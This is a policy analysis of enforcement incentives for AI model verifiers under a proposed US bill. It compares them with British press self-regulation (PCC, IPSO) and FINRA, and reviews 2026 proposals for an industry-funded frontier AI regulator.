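An IVO must report on its client at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report lists any failures the IVO found and recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about them, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. These duties also cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

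An IVO must send another report within seven days if it learns that an earlier finding of adequate safety is no longer valid or that a developer's account of its corrections is inaccurate.

This arrangement makes the IVO less likely to lose clients by being strict. When a regulator can choose whether to inform the government, a client may see informing as a betrayal. Under the bill, the IVO can reply that it had no choice and that any other IVO would have had to do the same. In the earlier example with three clients, suppose a critical report raised the client's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points instead of 50. Strictness would then be in the IVO's financial interest whenever leniency carried more than a one in fifteen chance of losing its license, down from one in six.

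Brundage and colleagues worried that developers could threaten to withhold access to their models. The bill would also weaken that threat by requiring a very large developer to give its IVO access to the unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer could impose security measures, but the IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in the report.

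The developer can still look for an IVO with lenient judgment. The IVO must decide whether a developer's safeguards are "acceptable", which in the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree widely about that. An IVO that wanted to please a client could conclude that the benefits outweighed the risk, without having to hide a failure. The Under Secretary would find this much harder to detect than a missing report.

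The Under Secretary could check an IVO's judgment by ordering an additional assessment at any time, including one that tries to reproduce the first IVO's findings. The bill does not require the same IVO to do it, so the government could ask a competitor. That would probably be the best way to find lenient reports, as long as the competitor did not hope to win the developer as a client.

The public would see less than the government. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of each regular report, including the recommended corrections. It does not have to publish its own response or the IVO's opinion of that response. Material sent to the Under Secretary under these rules is also exempt from freedom of information requests. The public could learn that an IVO had asked for a safeguard but would not necessarily learn whether the developer had added it.

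### Corrections that a developer may refuse

An IVO may refer any violation of the verification rules to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have chosen to take part. If an IVO determines that a model's safety failures pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also fall into one of several categories, such as help with a biological weapon.

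Courts and government officials would impose all of the penalties, which depend on what the developer did:

| What the developer does | Maximum penalty in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Fails to hire a licensed IVO | $1 million a day |
| Withholds records or systems the IVO needs | $1 million a day |
| Fails to respond to the IVO's report | $1 million a day |
| Misrepresents its corrections to the government | $1 million per violation, counted again for each day it continues |
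| Openly refuses a recommended correction | None under the verification rules |
| Violates an emergency order | $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison for people who do so willfully |

A developer must describe what it will do about each report, but section 5, which contains the verification rules, doesn't require it to make the changes the IVO recommends. The developer could reply within 14 days that it disagrees and will change nothing. The IVO would write that the reply was inadequate, the developer would forward that opinion to the Under Secretary, and both would have followed the rules. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce section 5, but the court could enforce only the duties in that section.

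A developer that promised a correction without intending to make it could be fined for misrepresentation, so the bill gives developers that plan to refuse a reason to say so.

Other parts of the bill could make some corrections binding. A developer must follow its own published framework, so it could owe up to $1 million a day for ignoring an IVO's recommendation to do something the developer had already committed to in its framework. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for frameworks and might add a safeguard that IVOs kept recommending. But this would require a formal rulemaking, and a new model could be on sale long before the rulemaking finished.

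For the most serious risks, the secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The secretary would have to let the developer respond first unless there was no time. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. The developer could ask the department for a quick hearing, but on most grounds it would have to wait until the order was final to challenge it in court.

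The bill has few steps between an IVO's recommendation and an emergency order, while Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid has several between persuasion and the loss of a license. Suppose an IVO concludes that a model needs better protection against theft, but sees no sign that anyone is about to steal it. The IVO can recommend the protection and report a refusal. If the secretary does not consider the danger imminent, nobody can make the developer follow the recommendation itself.

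The size of this gap depends on how "imminent" is interpreted. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A secretary could argue that a model which is easy to steal poses a present risk, even if the theft might be years away. Emergency orders would then cover many more cases, and IVOs would have to make many more referrals. A developer would surely dispute that interpretation in court.

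### What $1 million a day means to a developer

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, an average of about $137 million a day for each company. A fine of $1 million a day would take about 0.7% of that daily revenue.

Suppose such a developer withheld records from its IVO for 30 days so that it could release a model a month early. If a court treated this as a single continuing violation, the fine would be at most $30 million. If the early release raised the developer's revenue by 1% for the month, it would bring in about $41 million. A court might count each refused request as a separate violation, which would increase the fine. But the developer might also expect to avoid the fine altogether, since an IVO has to notice the violation and an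 attorney general has to bring a case.

The same $1 million fine would be severe for the smallest company that must hire an IVO. With $5 billion in revenue over three years, that company would take in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would be more than a fifth of a day's revenue. The bill sets the fine as a fixed amount, so it deters the largest developers least.

A court could order a large developer to hire an IVO, and disobeying that order would risk further penalties, so the developer could not simply pay the fine and go without one. An attorney general trying to enforce the law might find the court order more useful than the fine.

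State attorneys general could bring these cases if the federal government was reluctant to, which would reduce a developer's chance of escaping punishment by winning over one administration. However, a federal case would block new state cases about the same violations and suspend any already under way. A mild federal settlement could then end the matter if it resolved the violations with binding effect.

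### How an IVO keeps its license

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified did not have acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO can show that it reported the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make.

Without this exception, an IVO could lose its license for reporting honestly. It cannot force a client to correct anything, so every reported failure that the client then ignored would be evidence for revoking the IVO's license. The IVO would do better to say nothing and hope that no one noticed the failure. With the exception, the IVO can protect its license by reporting failures, and it risks the license if it stays silent, much as under Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives.

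Once an IVO has reported a problem, it has much less reason to care whether its client fixes it. The bill does not require the IVO to resign if the client ignores its advice, so it can keep both its license and the client. It might also list every conceivable weakness so that it can later point to whichever one caused harm. The Under Secretary would then receive long reports in which the serious problems were hard to find.

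The bill sets no fine for an IVO that breaks the rules, even one that knowingly misleads the government. It provides only for revoking the IVO's license, although the Under Secretary could add milder penalties when writing the licensing rules. If revocation is the only penalty, it may be too drastic to be credible, as Ayres and Braithwaite warned. The threat would be even less credible with few licensed IVOs, and supervisors in other industries, such as credit rating, have often hesitated to act.

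The bill bars nearly all lawsuits that could otherwise penalize an IVO. If a catastrophic risk from a model causes harm, the victims cannot sue the licensed IVO that assessed the model merely because it was careless, even extremely so. They can sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's willful misconduct caused it. If an IVO deliberately approved an unsafe model that later carried out a cyberattack, businesses that suffered only financial losses, even billions of dollars, would have no claim against the IVO.

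IVOs have a practical case for some protection from lawsuits. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could do more than $1 billion of damage. One lost lawsuit would bankrupt the IVO, and insurers might refuse to cover it, so few organizations would apply for a license without protection. But a cap on damages, or immunity for ordinary mistakes only, would also have protected IVOs while leaving them liable for gross carelessness.

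The immunity also seems to protect lenient IVOs better than strict ones. It covers claims over a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If an IVO warns of a risk that does not materialize, the developer could try to sue it for breach of contract or lost sales, and the immunity would probably not apply. In terms of the earlier formula, the bill lowers the expected loss from leniency but leaves the IVO to pay the legal costs of enforcement.

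The bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the Under Secretary. But an employee who knew that an IVO had softened a report to keep a client would have no such channel, although employees are among the people most likely to know.

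ARI also objects that the bill would override state safeguards. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning safety disclosures, audits or incident reports. SB 813 might remain valid because it doesn't require developers to do anything, but California could not later require them to use its IVOs.

### Letting developers hire their own referees

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal plan so far for independent verification of frontier AI. It argues that models are gaining abilities faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that a competitive market of expert verifiers could close the gap. Government would set the standard, and an organization with enough technical skill would test whether a model meets it, instead of the model's developer doing both.

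The AI Frontiers essay accepts that private verifiers may understand the technology better than a government agency does. It objects that developers would usually select and pay the organizations that certify them, which rewards leniency. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong.

Fathom's point about separate roles does not answer this, because an IVO can be separate from the developer and still depend on it for income. Fathom's argument is stronger for the FRONTIER Act than for SB 813, because a federal IVO would need a license and would have to send its findings to the government. A developer could still choose a lenient IVO, but it could not keep that IVO's report from the Under Secretary.

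The FRONTIER Act is less specific than SB 813 about payment. The bill bans fees that depend on the result for the yearly auditors who check whether developers follow their own frameworks, and it forbids auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. Section 5 contains no such bans for IVOs, although their judgments matter more. The bill instead requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs disclose their funding sources.

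Those rules would have to explain how an IVO can be independent of the AI industry while earning its fees from it. The Under Secretary would probably let IVOs charge developers for assessments but prohibit them from investing in developers or consulting for them. An IVO would still risk losing a client, because the July bill does not stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a critical report. So few companies meet the spending and revenue thresholds that one developer could easily provide a third or half of an IVO's income.

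The Under Secretary could reduce the problem without a new law by capping the share of an IVO's income that may come from one developer. The rules might also require IVOs to sign multi-year contracts and report any early dismissal. It is less clear that the rules could take the choice of IVO away from developers, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did with environmental auditors, because the bill gives developers the duty to retain one.

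The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would have to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence. Congress could use these reports to judge whether the market was working.

### Evaluators without licenses

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The organizations that evaluate models would not need a license under the draft, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

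Licensing would limit who can enter the market, and testers might start work sooner without it. But an evaluator with no license to revoke could keep working for any willing client, even after the government discovered it was lenient. If courts also could not make it pay for careless work, it would risk only its reputation, and a developer looking for leniency might not mind a bad reputation.

Anthropic's draft would also make it harder for the government to act on an evaluator's warning. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model and then defend the decision in court, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking the model. The draft would override some state laws too. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

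## British press regulators: fines that members could avoid by leaving

Since 1991, most British newspapers have belonged to a voluntary regulator. The first, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), could not fine members, and in 2011 it lost a large newspaper group that had stopped funding it. Its successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), binds members with long contracts and can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it has never fined anyone.

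### Northern & Shell leaves the Press Complaints Commission

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) handled complaints that newspapers and magazines had broken the industry's code of practice. If it upheld a complaint, it expected the publisher to print its critical ruling. A separate industry body, the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), collected a levy from publishers to pay for this work. The *PCC statement on Northern & Shell's withdrawal from press self-regulatory system* explains that the PCC stayed out of fundraising to preserve its independence. As with a pooled levy, no publisher paid the PCC directly, but this levy was voluntary.

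In November 2010 Northern & Shell, Richard Desmond's publishing group, told the PCC that it would withdraw on January 1, according to PressBoF's letter to Desmond (2010). PressBoF tried to persuade the group to stay but failed. On January 11, PressBoF (2011) announced that it was excluding the group's titles, which included the Daily Express, the Daily Star, their Sunday editions and OK! magazine. The group had now refused to pay twice since 2008.

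Exclusion was the harshest penalty available, but it gave Northern & Shell what it had already asked for. Afterwards the industry was keener to get the group back than to punish it further. Minutes from 2011 record the view that PressBoF should explore every means of bringing the group "back within the fold".

Outsiders could not work out how much money the PCC lost when Northern & Shell left, or who would make up the difference, because the national newspapers' contributions were secret. Slattery (2011) reported in *PCC budget not hit by Northern & Shell departure* that the PCC said its 2011 budget was already fixed and its service would not suffer. Northern & Shell gave money as its reason for leaving, so it apparently thought that membership was worth less than the levy.

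The PCC no longer had formal jurisdiction over several national newspapers. It could still help people word complaints about those papers, but it could not rule on them. The Express still corrected a false claim about disability benefits later that month, after the fact-checking charity Full Fact pointed out the error, according to the charity's *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011).

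The government set up the Leveson Inquiry in 2011, after journalists at the News of the World were found to have hacked people's phones. Lord Justice Leveson, who led it, concluded in 2012 that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) was "little more than a complaints-handling body" and that the industry had weakened the case for reform by presenting the PCC as a regulator. He recommended a new body with power to investigate publishers and fine them up to 1% of turnover, with a maximum of £1 million. He also thought a new system could be effective only if it covered all significant news publishers.

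### IPSO's contract with publishers

The industry launched IPSO in 2014 and gave it the power to impose the fines Leveson wanted, but otherwise mostly followed a plan that publishers had drawn up before he reported. The main improvement on the PCC was a contract that makes it harder to leave. Northern & Shell had left the PCC within seven weeks of announcing its decision. Under IPSO's *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025), a publisher can leave on the sixth anniversary of the contract, with a year's notice, and after that only once every five years. If a publisher's contract began in January 2025 and IPSO fined it in 2027, it would normally have to stay until January 2031.

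Publishers kept control over the rules. They fund IPSO through subscriptions to an industry body, the Regulatory Funding Company. Any change to IPSO's main regulations needs the funding company's consent and at least 66% of the votes publishers cast, including 66% in at least two of three sectors (national newspapers, regional newspapers and magazines). Votes are in proportion to subscriptions, so publishers that pay just over 34% of the total can block a change if everyone votes. A committee of the funding company also writes the Editors' Code, the standards IPSO enforces.

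IPSO's *Regulations* (2024) allow it to fine a publisher only after a standards investigation, in which a three-person panel formally examines the publisher's conduct. The fine applies only to a "systemic failure" and can be up to 1% of the annual UK turnover of the publications at fault, capped at £1 million (HSF Kramer, *IPSO issues guidance on using material taken from social media*, 2017). IPSO can also expel the publisher or charge it for the investigation.

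When publishers announced IPSO in July 2013, they said it would fine members for "serious or systemic" wrongdoing. By October the rules allowed fines only for breaches that were "serious and systemic". Under that wording, a newspaper might avoid a fine for ruining one person's life with a false story, because the breach might not be systemic, or for frequent small errors, because they might not be serious. IPSO has said that the change makes no significant difference.

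### Corrections instead of fines

IPSO had never opened a standards investigation or issued a fine as of its annual report for 2025, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026). The panel is the official body that decides whether a press regulator meets Leveson's criteria, and IPSO has not sought its approval.

IPSO does use a milder penalty. When it upholds a complaint, it can make the publisher print a correction or IPSO's ruling, and it decides where this must appear. It cannot order an apology. In 2025 it received 6,534 complaints and investigated 555, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025*. Of those 555, it upheld 53 and rejected 62. Publishers settled another 193 with the complainants, and IPSO closed the rest because they duplicated another complaint or the complainant gave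 up.

Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, emphasize that IPSO upheld only about 1% of complaints. They work for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation. The figure is weak evidence of leniency, because many complaints may have lacked merit or fallen outside the code. IPSO upheld 46% of the complaints it investigated and decided, so it is willing to rule against its members. It ruled against The Sun, for example, after a reporter seeking a comment at the home of a British aid worker's parents told them about a fatal airstrike in Gaza. But complainants have to do much of the work, and Sparkes and Chivers note that nearly a thousand gave up in 2025.

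It is less clear whether corrections change how newspapers behave. IPSO upheld 52 complaints in 2023, 43 in 2024 and 53 in 2025. This suggests no overall improvement, although the numbers also depend on who complains. The Telegraph alone had 12 breaches in 2025.

The best evidence about a single publication comes from the Jewish Chronicle, a weekly newspaper. According to Byline Times (2023), a news outlet critical of IPSO, IPSO found that the newspaper broke the code 15 times in 2018 and 2019, 18 times from 2020 to mid-2021, and eight times over roughly the next two years. The rate fell from about 12 breaches a year in the second period to about four in the third. IPSO had been monitoring the newspaper and had made its editorial staff attend training in 2021.

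IPSO considered a standards investigation that December but decided to wait and see whether the training worked. It stopped active monitoring in February 2023, satisfied with the improvement. Within months, its complaints committee called the newspaper's conduct in another case "unacceptable". In 2024 the newspaper had to remove a freelance journalist's disputed articles about the war in Gaza. IPSO again decided against an investigation, because the newspaper had tightened its checks on freelancers and hired more staff.

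The training may well have helped, but the newspaper also got a new editor and had paid libel settlements during the worst period, which could have reduced the breaches without IPSO. The case also shows that a publisher can commit many breaches without being fined, since 41 in under six years did not lead to an investigation.

### Section 40 and the cost of staying outside

After Leveson's report, a royal charter created the Press Recognition Panel to approve regulators that met his criteria. Membership was voluntary, but section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have given publishers a financial reason to join an approved regulator.

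A publisher that did not join an approved regulator would generally have had to pay both sides' legal costs when sued, even if it won. A publisher that joined would have been protected from paying its opponent's costs, as Pinsent Masons' *'Leveson 2' scrapped and media case cost laws to be repealed* explains. If a libel case cost each side £500,000, a publisher that had not joined could win and still pay £1 million, as much as IPSO's maximum fine. Several such cases a year would have made joining much cheaper than staying out.

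Membership of IPSO would not have helped, because IPSO was not approved. IPSO also has a reason not to apply, because its contract lets publishers leave on seven days' notice if it seeks recognition under a charter whose terms the industry has not accepted. The panel approved a smaller rival, Impress, but most large publishers refused to join it. Impress also had trouble keeping members. In 2017 the editor of the Caerphilly Observer, a founder member, tried to resign and was told he could not simply walk away. He removed the Impress logos from his newspaper, and Impress terminated his membership, according to the News Media Association's *IMPRESS Founder Member Quits Regulator* (2017).

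Ministers never made the further decision needed to bring Section 40 into effect. Publishers campaigned against it, calling it state pressure on a free press. Guy Black, a Conservative peer and former chairman of PressBoF, said that it held "a gun to the head" of newspapers. Ministers came to agree that it could discourage legitimate journalism, and the Conservatives promised to repeal it. Parliament repealed it in the *Media Act 2024*, over the objections of some peers.

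Ministers also argued that IPSO's existence had removed the need for Leveson's stronger measures, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *A Review of IPSO's Complaints Process and Related Issues* (2024). In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, an industry regulator is just strict enough to keep the government from stepping in. IPSO kept the government out without fining anyone, and the repeal then removed much of the remaining threat of intervention.

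### Whether an unused fine can deter

IPSO's chief executive, Charlotte Dewar, argues that a standards investigation should be a last resort and that working with publishers improves standards more effectively. A fine could deter publishers without ever being imposed. There was some evidence for this in 2016, when an external reviewer, Joseph Pilling, found that publishers took the threat "extremely seriously" and thought an investigation was bound to happen soon.

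The standards investigation that publishers feared in 2016 did not happen. In 2023 a second reviewer, the retired civil servant Bill Jeffrey, concluded that the chance of a future investigation was "remote" (Tobitt, 2023, *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation*). Publishers can read that review too, so their fear in 2016 is poor evidence that they are still afraid ten years later.

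The fine also falls short of the conditions for a credible penalty, starting with being large enough to deter. If a newspaper expected to make an extra £50,000 by publishing intrusive stories, a £1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined was above 5%. IPSO upheld 148 complaints from 2023 to 2025 and fined nobody, so publishers have little reason to think the chance is that high.

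A fine also works only if the publisher would rather pay it than leave. IPSO is much stronger than the PCC in this respect, because its contract would let it pursue a fine in court while the publisher was still a member. But a publisher might lose little by leaving at the next opportunity, since The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Independent and the Evening Standard all operate outside IPSO. According to Byline Times (2023), The Sun reportedly hinted that year that it might reconsider its membership, and the editor of The Spectator openly made a similar threat. All the major publishers had renewed their contracts in 2019, so such threats may be partly bluff.

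IPSO does worst on the last condition, that it must lose less by punishing a publisher than by being lenient. A fine could provoke a legal dispute and eventually drive away a large subscriber. The money would go into a fund reserved for investigations and enforcement. Leniency carries almost no risk for IPSO, because no supervisor can revoke its license or cut its income. The Press Recognition Panel can criticize IPSO but not punish it. Even a small risk of losing members could therefore deter IPSO from imposing a fine.

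Money may not explain IPSO's restraint. Jeffrey found "no sign of improper influence by the industry on complaints decisions", and IPSO's staff may believe that training works better. The rules also leave a large gap between a correction and a full investigation, which Jeffrey called the "nuclear" option. He suggested a middle category of "serious breach" that could lead to a fine. IPSO's response in January 2024 left new penalties for its board to discuss, and by May 2026 it had still fined nobody. Hacked Off points out that even a full investigation could end in a fine of just £100.

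### What a voluntary AI regulator could copy

A voluntary AI regulator could use a contract like IPSO's to stop a developer from leaving as soon as it faced a penalty. California's voluntary scheme has no such protection. A developer with a five-year contract would probably release many models before it could leave. But developers might refuse to sign such a contract, so a regulator that is more likely to collect its fines has to offer them more in return for joining.

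A private AI regulator could offer its members legal protection, but section 40 shows how uncertain that is. Publishers could ignore the incentive for 11 years because they expected ministers never to bring it into force. AI developers could do the same if a law left the benefits of membership, or the disadvantages of staying out, to a later government decision. The free press argument would be weaker for most AI rules, but developers also have money and access to politicians. A law that took effect on a fixed date would be harder to wait out.

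A longer contract would not make the regulator itself stricter. That would require someone outside the industry who could penalize it for leniency, and developers should not control its rules. Under IPSO's voting system, a developer that paid 40% of the subscriptions could block any new penalty alone. The regulator would also need fines small enough to use for a first serious violation, such as skipping a required safety test, so that developers would see it punish someone before a more dangerous case arose.

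## FINRA and the proposals for a similar body for frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US securities brokers, and every year it fines some of the firms that fund it. It can do this because brokers must belong to it and have no other regulator to join. In 2026 several people and companies proposed a similar body for frontier AI. That body might have only five members, while FINRA has thousands, and it could depend on each of them for much more than fees.

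### Why brokers stay when FINRA fines them

FINRA is a private nonprofit organization that writes rules for about 3,200 member firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Although a British newspaper can leave IPSO and keep publishing, a brokerage that leaves FINRA usually has to stop trading. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, calls participation "practically indispensable" for most brokerages.

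A brokerage's exit cost is therefore roughly the value of its whole business. Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year and FINRA fines it $5 million. The firm may appeal, but it will not close down to avoid the fine, so FINRA can expect to keep collecting the firm's fees.

FINRA would lose little even if the firm did close. Most of its funding comes from three regulatory fees (FINRA, 2024), which depend on a firm's revenue, trades and registered staff. If a firm closes and its customers and brokers move to other members, FINRA collects most of those fees from the other members instead.

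Firms cannot negotiate their fees either. According to FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*, the 2025 fee on revenue was $1,200 for the first $1 million and 0.1732% of revenue between $1 million and $25 million, with other rates above that. A brokerage with $10 million in revenue owed about $16,800, whether or not FINRA had recently penalized it. To change a fee, FINRA has to file a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

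The SEC also gives FINRA a reason not to be too lenient. Frazier recounts that in the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the stock exchanges to police themselves while the government kept a loaded "shotgun" behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress let the SEC review more of the private bodies' decisions and change their rules. The SEC can now add to or delete any rule of a body it supervises (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). It can also enforce securities law against a brokerage directly. FINRA therefore resembles the self-regulatory organization in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, which has to be strict enough to keep the government from stepping in.

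### FINRA's income and what it does with fines

FINRA had operating revenue of $1,663.0 million in 2025, up from $1,619.5 million in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Members' regulatory fees supplied $990.9 million of this, up from $958.8 million. Another $386.5 million came from charges for services such as registration and qualifying exams. The remaining $285.6 million came from contracts, mainly for running a database of trades and monitoring stock exchanges.

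Regulatory fees averaged about $310,000 per firm, which is 0.02% of FINRA's operating revenue. The largest firms pay much more, but FINRA also has $2.3 billion in reserves, more than it spends in a year, so it could survive the loss of several large members.

FINRA collected $77.6 million in fines in 2025, less than 5% of its operating revenue. That year its board approved $150 million in rebates to members, about twice the amount of the fines, because heavy trading had raised more in fees than FINRA expected. FINRA is therefore far from depending on fines for its income, a dependence that can bias a regulator toward easy cases.

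FINRA also restricts how it spends the money. Its annual budget assumes that it will impose no fines, and staff pay does not depend on them. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists four permitted uses, and the board or its finance committee has to approve each project:

- one-time investments that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
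- investments that new legal or audit requirements make necessary
- rebuilding reserves that have fallen too low

These rules weaken FINRA's incentive to impose fines but do not quite remove it. In 2025 FINRA spent $84.9 million on projects that qualified for fine money. It had imposed $74.2 million in fines (the annual report's higher figure includes illegal profits that firms had to give up), so it paid the other $10.7 million from reserves and surplus. An extra $10 million in fines would have saved FINRA $10 million of its own money. Sending all fines to the Treasury or to harmed investors would end this incentive.

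The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) handles fines differently. It writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises it. Under NERC's rules of procedure, fines collected in the United States go toward the enforcing body's budget for a later year, which reduces the levies the industry pays. If the budget is $100 million and the body has collected $5 million in fines, the industry pays $95 million, and the body has no more to spend than if it had fined nobody.

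This works well in an industry with many companies. A company that pays 1% of the levies would get back only $50,000 of a $5 million fine. If five AI developers shared the levies equally, the fined developer would get back $1 million, a fifth of its fine. Each of its four rivals would also save $1 million, which might make them keener on enforcement.

### How strict FINRA is with its members

In 2025, FINRA expelled one firm and suspended four. It also barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235. In the previous five years, it expelled 19 firms, or about one member in 850 a year, and suspended 16, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. In each of those five years, it ordered firms and brokers to pay at least $60 million in fines and illegal profits.

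FINRA has also punished large firms. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports a $26 million fine against two companies in the Robinhood group for poor supervision and weak controls on money laundering. That was about a third of all the fines FINRA imposed in 2025. According to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, total fines would have fallen by 15% without it, and disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025.

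The main criticism of FINRA is that it is too lenient with the large firms that pay most of its bills. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) collects several versions of this criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said that FINRA favors brokerages over investors, and whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about bad brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules. For example, a firm that saved $10 million a year by understaffing compliance and paid a $15 million fine every third year would still be $15 million better off over three years.

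SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that handle securities cases, looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although SLCG analyzed public records and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it.

FINRA replies that counts of formal actions leave out investigations it resolved informally and its work to help firms comply. In 2025 it expanded a program that lets firms fix possible systemic problems early, without a formal review, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the falling number of cases proves leniency, but it doesn't address Bennett's complaint about the size of the fines.

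Executives at small brokerages have long complained privately that FINRA picks on them because they lack the resources or clout to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). If they and Bennett are both right, FINRA is tougher on small members than on large ones. The reason may be that large firms have better lawyers, not that they pay more in fees, and every member of a frontier AI body would have very good lawyers.

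### The Alpine ruling on expulsion

In March 2022 FINRA fined the brokerage Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In April 2023, while that appeal was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. FINRA had concluded that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, collecting over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

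Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. On November 22, 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington decided by two votes to one that FINRA could not use the fast proceeding to expel Alpine before the SEC could review the case. The law firm Stradley Ronon explains that the court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government powers that Congress can give to a private body. The ruling was preliminary, and the court found only that Alpine was likely to win on this point and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

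The court treated immediate expulsion differently from FINRA's other penalties. An expelled firm has to close its securities business, and the SEC cannot undo the closure by later deciding that FINRA was wrong, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. The ruling therefore left FINRA free to fine a firm without waiting for the SEC.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case on June 2, 2025. The same day, FINRA moved to change its rules so that fast expulsions would not take effect before SEC review, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of Alpine's remaining claims and ruled that another, over the right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine planned to appeal again, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat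 in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, so a higher court could still limit FINRA further.

FINRA can still credibly threaten to expel a firm, but it has to wait longer before expelling one. Four years after FINRA first ordered Alpine's expulsion, the two sides were still in court. A delay that long would make an AI regulator useless against a dangerous model, because the developer would probably replace the model several times before the case ended. Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for the government's review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

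### The AI versions of FINRA

The US government's treatment of new models in June 2026 made a permanent regulator look more attractive. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas writes that both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Thomas, who had suggested an AI version of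 FINRA in April, published a detailed design on July 30.

Two other developers had released plans in June that give government a larger role: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026).

| Plan | Who pays | Who punishes | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | The AI industry | The FARO, under a federal agency | What the penalties are and how members divide the cost |
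| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the AI industry | The body, by failing a model, once its tests are compulsory | Fines, appeals and each company's share of the cost |
| The plan developed with Bessent | Presumably the AI industry | A new body under the SEC | Fees, penalties and access to models |
| Thomas's design | Companies that provide computing power | The private body for small violations, its supervisor for major ones | The rate of the levy and the size of the fines |
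| OpenAI's framework | Taxpayers for a federal evaluator, developers for their auditors | Probably government and the courts | What the "enforceable consequences" are |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers, for their evaluators | Government | Whether officials need a court's approval to block a model |

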